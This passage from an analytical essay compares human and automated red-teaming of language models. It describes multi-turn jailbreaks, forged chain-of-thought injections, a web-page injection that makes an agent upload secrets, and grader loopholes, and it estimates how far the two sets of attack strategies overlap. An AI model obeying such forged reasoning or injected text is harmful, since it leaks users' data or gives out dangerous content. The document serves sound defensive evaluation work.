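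The effect also depended on the tactic. Burying a request among irrelevant instructions tended to work better in a single message. Telling the model to carry on after a refusal seemed to need a conversation, presumably because a single message contains no earlier refusal.

This test probably understates what a live conversation adds. People wrote the later messages in response to other models' answers, and the replayed messages stay the same even when a new model answers differently. All four targets also date from 2024, and a newer model might be better at recognising a harmful request when all its parts are in one place.

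Many comparisons of one turn with several lack another control, which is to give the single-turn attacker an equal number of separate attempts. *AutoAdv* reported that an automated attacker succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five. Five independent single attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.65^5 ≈ 0.88.

FERRET succeeded 13.7% of the time with one turn, so the same calculation for three attempts gives

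1 − 0.863^3 ≈ 0.36,

which is well above the 21.7% it achieved with three turns. Real retries usually gain less than this formula predicts, so the calculations do not show that separate attempts would have done as well. But without a test of real retries, neither result is good evidence that the conversation itself made the difference.

*MT-JailBench* can't settle the question because all of its attacks use several turns. It does compare running Crescendo's single strategy many times, with random variation, to X-Teaming's approach of using a different strategy for each run. Both eventually succeeded about equally often, but Crescendo reached a high success rate sooner. Having many conversational strategies may matter less than writing good messages and making enough attempts.

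People thus seem to find many of their attacks through conversation, but a large share of those attacks work without it once someone has written them down. Some of the apparent human advantage in conversation may come from learning from replies, which programs such as GPT-Red and Anvil can now do too.

### Planted text that passes for the model's own reasoning

A fake chain of thought, as OpenAI calls it, is text that an attacker writes to look like a model's own reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer and then rely on it, so a model may act on the planted text as if it had already thought the matter through. The attacker can put the text in a message or in a web page that an agent reads. This attack fits neither the conversational nor the token-level category, because the text is readable but exploits a weakness that human listeners don't have, since people rarely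 mistake a stranger's note for their own thoughts.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, call their version chain-of-thought forgery. A model reads everything as one stream of text, with tags marking whether each part comes from the user, an outside tool or the model itself. The tags are supposed to determine how much authority each part has, but Ye and colleagues argue that models largely infer the source from how the text sounds.

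To test the attack, they had a language model write false reasoning for each of 313 harmful requests and sent each one in a single message, with no retries. The targets were six OpenAI models that almost never complied with the plain requests or with standard jailbreaks. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time on average, with rates above 80% on o4-mini and two open models and between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models.

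They also hid instructions in a web page to make an agent upload a file of secrets. An ordinary injection succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where it reached 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model.

The quality of the reasoning hardly mattered. Forgeries that gave an absurd excuse for complying, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. But when another model reworded the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The attack resembles a gradient attack in that it works through the form of the text rather than its argument.

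Ye and colleagues then examined the internal activity of open models. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from that activity. Since only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only their effect on the activity. On average, it gave the forged text a 79% probability of being the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for the real reasoning and 29% for the reworded forgeries. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest. The researchers could not measure this in GPT-5, whose internals are private, so it is only an inference that GPT-5 fails for the same reason.

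A second experiment suggests that some attacks that look like social engineering work in a similar way. The researchers wrapped one fixed command in 212 different templates, some of which simply stated that the text came from the user. The more strongly the model's internal activity represented the command as coming from the user, the more often the agent obeyed, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. Posing as the user or an authority was also one of the most common strategies in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Those attacks may have led the agents to misidentify the source of the command, and the story around it may have mattered less than the attackers thought.

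OpenAI and the outside researchers give slightly different accounts of who found the fake chain of thought first. Wallace and colleagues state that the attack was new when GPT-Red discovered it, and describe Ye and colleagues' work as concurrent. The outside researchers told MIT Technology Review that they came up with a very similar attack around the same time. Their attack was part of a winning entry in a red-teaming contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the researchers first mentioned theirs in a blog post. The researchers could have found their version well before that post, so OpenAI's reply does not establish who had the idea first.

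People had probably used a cruder version before either of them, since fake reasoning was already common in Gray Swan's first competition in early 2025. The later attacks may have improved on it by closely matching the target's own style. Ye and colleagues' rewording test suggests that this match is important.

GPT-Red's discovery still weakens the claim that human strategies do not emerge from automated training. Wallace and colleagues saw simple attempts to override instructions early in training, while fake reasoning appeared only later. But GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, whose training data may already have included descriptions of similar attacks.

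OpenAI has since trained its models to resist the attack. In a test with new examples from GPT-Red, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the time. Ye and colleagues argue that this kind of training may only teach a model to recognise known attacks, without making it better at telling who is speaking. A model that learns to discount any text that sounds like reasoning may also start to discount its own reasoning.

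### Which attackers have found each type of failure

The table records whether people and programs have each produced working examples. It counts a program's examples even when people suggested the strategy, so it shows what each can produce, but not who had the idea.

| Failure type | People | Programs | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social framing | Yes. Role-play and false authority are common in competitions. | Yes. GPT-Red posed as an administrator to the vending machine agent. | Strong for both |
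| Multi-turn build-up | Yes. Over 90% of successful attacks in Li and colleagues' study took several turns. | Yes. X-Teaming and Crescendo broke GPT-5, and Anvil broke newer models. | Strong for both, but many of the human attacks also work as one message |
| Rewording and translation | Yes. Bounty hunters reworded questions until they looked harmless. | Yes. This was one of Anvil's two main methods. | Good for both, though the evidence on Anvil comes from Anthropic alone |
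| Imitation of the model's own format | Yes. Competitors used fake message markers, and Ye and colleagues forged reasoning. | Yes. GPT-Red found the fake chain of thought. | Strong for both, with the order of discovery in dispute |
| Unreadable strings | No clear case. Ciphers come closest, but their authors can read them. | Yes. Gradient attacks produce them routinely. | Strong for older open models, very thin for the leading models of 2026 |
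| Grader loopholes | Yes. One competitor satisfied a rule about writing in French by having the agent repeat a single word. | Yes. One of OpenAI's attackers asked for Chinese, which the grader counted as forbidden symbols. | Clear examples on both sides, but no reliable rates |

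## How far the two sets of findings overlap

People and programs have both produced examples of almost every broad type of attack, but that doesn't show how much their findings overlap. The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic, which sorted samples of human attacks and Anvil's attacks into 54 strategies. People and Anvil both used 30 of them, only people used 18, and only Anvil used 6. Sorting the same attacks differently could have given quite different numbers.

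### Prompts, targets and strategies

Counting identical prompts would show almost no overlap, because two people with the same idea will word it differently, and so will a person and a language model. Even a ten-word message with five plausible choices for each word has nearly ten million (5^10) versions.

Counting broken targets is easier, because it only requires checking whether both sides got past the same safeguard on the same task. On this measure, one side's successes often include all of the other's. In the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, people succeeded on all 29 scenarios that both sides attempted, so the automated search broke no additional ones. In Anthropic's cyber tests a year later, Anvil broke all 24 pairs of task and model, including every pair that the outside experts broke. 智东西 adds that Anvil also succeeded on the other tasks the experts had failed, which came from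 the Chrome benchmark and a set based on the Firefox browser.

Two attackers can break the same target through different weaknesses. One might pose as an administrator while the other disguises the harmful text, and a developer who fixes only the first weakness leaves the second open. An automated program that breaks every target people break may therefore still miss some of the weaknesses they found.

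Overlap is even harder to judge from success rates alone. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios in its copy of a prompt injection competition, compared with 13% for people. If both figures are shares of the same scenarios, the overlap could be anywhere from none of the scenarios to 13% of them. It could be none because the 16% on which GPT-Red failed could include every scenario on which people succeeded.

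OpenAI could settle how far the two sets of findings overlap by publishing which scenarios people broke and which GPT-Red broke. The data would suit this comparison well because, according to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, researchers removed the human attack from each scenario before GPT-Red wrote its own, so people and the program proposed their attacks independently.

### Three ways to group attacks

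How much human and automated strategies overlap depends on which attacks are counted as the same. Suppose people translate a forbidden request into ten languages and a program translates it into ten others. The overlap is complete if translation counts as one strategy, but there is none if each language counts as a separate strategy.

One approach is to group attacks by the similarity of their text. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, a, and a program compares it with the list for another text, b, by calculating

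similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, treated as vectors, so the result is 1 when they point in the same direction. The program then groups texts whose similarity is above a threshold. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but a lower threshold produces fewer, broader groups and usually more overlap.

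Similar texts also tend to share a subject rather than a method. In a memo on its 2022 study of crowdworkers, Anthropic describes plotting the attacks and picking out clusters, which included violence, adult content, misinformation, and offensive terms that start with a given letter. Only the last describes a way of attacking. The others are kinds of harm, and they helped Anthropic see where its models were weak. For example, the crowdworkers rated their misinformation attacks as more successful than those about digital piracy. But a role-play about violence will probably be closer on such a plot to a plain request about violence than to a role-play about misinformation.

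Beutel and colleagues' measure of style reduces this problem by leaving out each attack's goal. Ciphers are harder to handle because two messages in different ciphers use the same strategy but may share no words. A high similarity threshold is useful instead for finding copies. When Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks with nearly the same wording, they found that people had reused templates rather than reached the same idea independently.

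A human reader can recognise the same idea in different wordings, but many attacks contain more than one idea. Li and colleagues sorted their red-teamers' attacks into seven tactics. One example they labelled obfuscation hides the harmful request in unusual characters that look like ordinary letters, but it also sets up a game of opposites. Another reader might have thought the game was more important and grouped the attack with other kinds of pretence. If one reader labelled the human attacks and another the automated ones, a difference like this could make a shared strategy look like two separate ones.

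Reading is also slow. At one minute each, reading the 271,588 attempts in the indirect injection competition would take about 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. In a comparison like this, at least two people should label some of the same attacks without knowing who wrote them, so that readers can see how often the labels agree.

A language model can label every attack, and its instructions can tell it to ignore the subject. Dziemian and colleagues used models in this way to apply a list of 27 strategies, and an average attempt received four labels. The number of labels matters as much as the list. If every strategy were equally common and attacks combined them at random, two attacks with one label each would match 3.7% of the time. Two attacks with four labels each would share at least one label with probability

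1 − C(23, 4) / C(27, 4) = 1 − 8,855 / 17,550 ≈ 0.50,

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. Half of all pairs would thus appear to overlap by chance, and more than half if some strategies are much more common than others, as they were in that competition.

### Fifty-four strategies

Anthropic also used a language model. According to 智东西, its researchers sampled the attack records of human testers and Anvil, had Claude summarise how each attack worked, and grouped the summaries into 54 strategies. Summarising first should remove much of the subject matter and wording that can distort a direct comparison of the texts. The attacks probably come from the tests of Anthropic's biology safeguards, which 智东西 describes alongside this exercise.

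| | Anvil used it | Anvil did not use it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People used it | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| People did not use it | 6 | Unknown | |
| Total | 36 | | |

People used 48 strategies and Anvil used 36. Thirty were common to both, which is 62.5% of the human strategies and 83% of Anvil's. A developer who relied only on Anvil would have missed the 18 strategies that only people used.

However, the human results come from a group of people, while Anvil is one system running many sessions of similar models. Much of the difference in range may come from having many participants with different knowledge and habits. The comparison doesn't show that a typical bounty hunter uses more strategies than Anvil, and it would be surprising if one did.

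Some of the gaps may also come from sampling. If 1% of Anvil's attacks use a certain strategy, a random sample of 200 attacks will miss it with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. A sample of 50 will miss it about 61% of the time. 智东西 does not give the sizes of Anthropic's samples, so Anvil may have used some of the 18 strategies in attacks that Claude never summarised, and people may likewise have used some of Anvil's six.

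Claude's decisions about grouping could matter just as much. Suppose four strategies in the human column were the same as four in Anvil's, but Claude separated them because the two sides carried them out differently. Merging the duplicates would leave 50 strategies, 34 of them used by both sides. Anvil would then have used 71% of the human strategies instead of 62.5%, and people would have used 94% of Anvil's. Claude could equally have merged strategies that differ in important ways, which would make the published overlap too high.

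Anvil runs on Claude, so Claude models both produced one of the two sets of attacks and grouped the attacks in both. Claude may describe its own attacks in more consistent terms, or draw finer distinctions among them. It isn't clear which way this would bias the result. Anthropic could check by having people and a model from another company group the same attacks without knowing which ones came from Anvil.

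The counts also include failed attacks, so a strategy may appear on both sides even if it worked for people and failed for Anvil. Identifying failures in the safeguards also requires knowing how well each strategy worked.

Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, and people scored higher on at most nine. If each side were equally likely to score higher on each strategy, Anvil would lead on 21 or more about 2% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. 智东西 does not define the score, but the score probably measures severity, because Anthropic ranked jailbreaks in the biology tests that way. If so, Anvil usually got answers that were more harmful than those people got with the same strategy.

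Scores differ more between the strategies that only one side used, with a median of 0.65 for the six that only Anvil used and 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. Despite the lower median, Anvil may have missed some strong strategies. At least nine of the 18 scored 0.38 or more, and a few may have scored as high as Anvil's best. For a safeguard against biological weapons, one severe jailbreak matters more than the median score of its group.

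Anvil may also have dropped weak strategies sooner than the bounty participants did. It apparently has access to the classifier's scores, so it can drop an unpromising idea early, and that idea would seldom appear in a sample of its attacks. Bounty participants who see only the replies may keep trying a weak idea for hours. Some of the 18 could therefore be strategies that Anvil considered or tried briefly and gave up.

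### Estimating what both sides missed

The empty cell in the table stands for the number of strategies that would work against the safeguards but that neither side used. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. In a method called capture-recapture, they catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If a quarter of the second group has marks, they infer that the first catch was about a quarter of all the fish.

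Let N be the unknown total number of strategies. People found H = 48, Anvil found A = 36, and both found B = 30. If the two searches were independent, Anvil's chance of finding a strategy would not depend on whether people had found it. Its share of the human strategies should then be about the same as its share of all strategies:

B / H = A / N.

Solving for N gives

N = H × A / B = 48 × 36 / 30 = 57.6.

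The two sides found 54 between them, so the estimate is that both missed about four. The same number comes more directly from the other cells of the table:

missed by both = (people only × Anvil only) / both = 18 × 6 / 30 = 3.6.

A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total only slightly, to 57.5. The usual formula for chance variation gives a standard error of about 2.5, which implies a range from the 54 already known to about 62. This range doesn't account for the possibility that the searches were not independent, which is a much larger problem than chance variation.

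Anvil's search was probably not independent of what people already knew. Researchers can give it starting strategies, and Claude's training data presumably includes descriptions of many human jailbreaks. Suppose that people had supplied ten of the 30 shared strategies, and that Anvil would not have found them by itself. The independent counts would then be 20 shared, 28 found only by people and 6 found only by Anvil. The estimate of what both missed becomes

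28 × 6 / 20 = 8.4,

more than twice as high. If people had supplied 20 of the 30, it would be about 23.

Two searches can miss the same weaknesses even if they never share information, because some weaknesses are harder to find than others. Suppose a safeguard has 80 weaknesses. Forty are easy to find, and each search has a 90% chance of finding any given one. The other forty are hard to find, and the chance is 10%.

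| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Found by each side | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Found by both | 32.4 | 0.4 | 32.8 |
| Missed by both | 0.4 | 32.4 | 32.8 |

A large overlap can mean that both sides found the same easy weaknesses, rather than that few weaknesses remain. Here the two sides missed about 33 weaknesses, nearly all of them hard. Someone who saw only the totals would estimate that there were 40 × 40 / 32.8 ≈ 49 weaknesses, and that the two sides had missed fewer than two.

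The formula can also give too high a total if people are good at finding some strategies and programs at finding others, because few strategies would then be shared. Mistakenly splitting a shared strategy in two has the same effect. With Anvil, the first problem is probably the smaller influence, because Anvil writes readable text and learned from human writing, so it resembles a human attacker more than a gradient attack does. The estimate of four is more likely to be too low than too high.

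The fish analogy is also limited because strategies, unlike the fish in a lake, have no definite number. The count depends on how finely someone divides them, and a new kind of safeguard or a new tool for agents can make new strategies possible. The estimate applies at most to strategies at the level of detail Claude used, against the safeguards Anthropic tested.

### Starting a program from human attacks

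Giving an automated search human ideas can make it more productive, but it also makes the results harder to compare with human ones. OpenAI's work on GPT-Red shows why developers do it anyway. OpenAI writes in its announcement that exercises with human attackers produce valuable examples but cannot supply the volume and diversity of attacks needed to train a model. GPT-Red can supply both. Wallace and colleagues report in the technical paper that GPT-Red is easy to steer with a few example attacks or general guidance on strategy. OpenAI can therefore give it a successful human attack and ask for many more of the same kind.

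If a person finds one attack and GPT-Red writes a thousand variations of it, the program has produced nearly all the attacks but perhaps none of the strategies. The variations should not count as a thousand cases of the program independently finding what the person found. They are still useful, because some may work where the original failed, and training on them may teach a model to resist the idea instead of one wording.

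Anthropic also reuses strategies that have already worked. For its tests of leaks of hidden reasoning, it built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with one such strategy. 智东西 reports that starting Anvil from this library cut the time for an evaluation from about a day to three hours without changing how different versions of the safeguards ranked. This is a sensible way to compare versions quickly but a poor way to look for new strategies, because every session begins with an old one.

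Developers could keep the two purposes apart by running some sessions without human examples and recording where each strategy came from. A comparison could then separate the strategies a program found without help from those it was given, although it would still be hard to tell whether the program's own strategies came from the underlying model's training data. Even a careful record might not settle who found a strategy first, as the dispute over the fake chain-of-thought attack shows.

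### Whether fixing one set protects against the other

To measure overlap without grouping attacks, a developer can train a model to resist the attacks that one side found, then test it on the other side's. If the training also protects the model against the second set, the two sets probably exploit some of the same weaknesses, even if they look different.

OpenAI has published a result of this kind. It trained GPT-5.6 partly on GPT-Red's attacks, then tested the model on held-out attacks that people had written for the 2025 indirect injection competition. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The automatic grader recorded one success, but a human check found that this was a grading error. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, an older set of attacks written by players of an online game.

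GPT-Red's own attacks were a harder test for GPT-5.6 than the human attacks. OpenAI measured how often each one succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back some sets of tasks and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6's rate of successful defense on these unfamiliar attacks and tasks rose above 50% and reached at most 89%, compared with 100% on the human attacks.

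The improvement doesn't show that GPT-Red had already covered everything people found, because some of it may come from other training or from a more capable model. OpenAI didn't report a test of the same model trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained without GPT-Red, resisted every attack that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL in the competition's transfer tests. Earlier GPT models can't easily serve as a control, because OpenAI has trained its models on attacks from precursors of GPT-Red since about GPT-5.2.

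Training on GPT-Red's attacks appears to protect models against human attacks, but earlier robustness training does not appear to protect them against GPT-Red's. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-5.1 as a model with substantial robustness training that included no attacks from strong automated red-teamers. It resisted only 5.2% of a set of GPT-Red's fake chain-of-thought attacks. They note that the usual training data, which can come from people, prompted language models and real attacks, is limited in size, so models learn to resist the particular patterns in it and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

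However, the two tests were not equally hard. GPT-Red's attacks were new to GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had developed them by practising on many defenders. People had written the human attacks for other models, at least several months before GPT-5.6 was tested on them. Reusing old attacks also leaves out what people do best, which is to read a refusal and change their approach.

In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, a fixed attack succeeded on none of the scenarios in their comparison, while people who could adapt succeeded on all of them. Anthropic's work on hidden reasoning shows the same difference with one set of safeguards. 智东西 reports that the share of fixed attacks that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4% as Anthropic improved the classifiers. Anvil, which could adapt, still got through but needed about three times as many requests. These figures measure different things, but anyone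 who saw only the fixed-attack result would think the problem had almost disappeared.

A perfect score on old attacks can also be consistent with dozens of successes in a large competition. Suppose a developer replays 1,000 attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, 12,000 new attempts of the same quality, about as many as Opus 4.5 faced in a competition, would produce 36 successes on average. There might be more if participants learned from their failures.

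There seems to be no published test in which a large group of people wrote new prompt injections for GPT-5.6. The nearest evidence concerns jailbreaks. UK AISI reportedly found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing before the model's release. These findings show that people could still find serious weaknesses in a model that resisted every old human injection. They do not show that the model's protection against injections would fail, because GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection. OpenAI reproduces and fixes jailbreaks that people report, then tests the model on them again. Replaying the same attacks can confirm a fix, but it does not show whether a small change to the attack would get around it.

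A better experiment would use two versions of one model, identical except that only one was trained on GPT-Red's attacks. People would attack both without knowing which was which, with the same prizes and number of attempts for each. If GPT-Red finds most of what people find, people should succeed far less often against the version trained on its attacks. Attacks that worked on both versions would point to weaknesses that GPT-Red had missed or that OpenAI's training had failed to fix.
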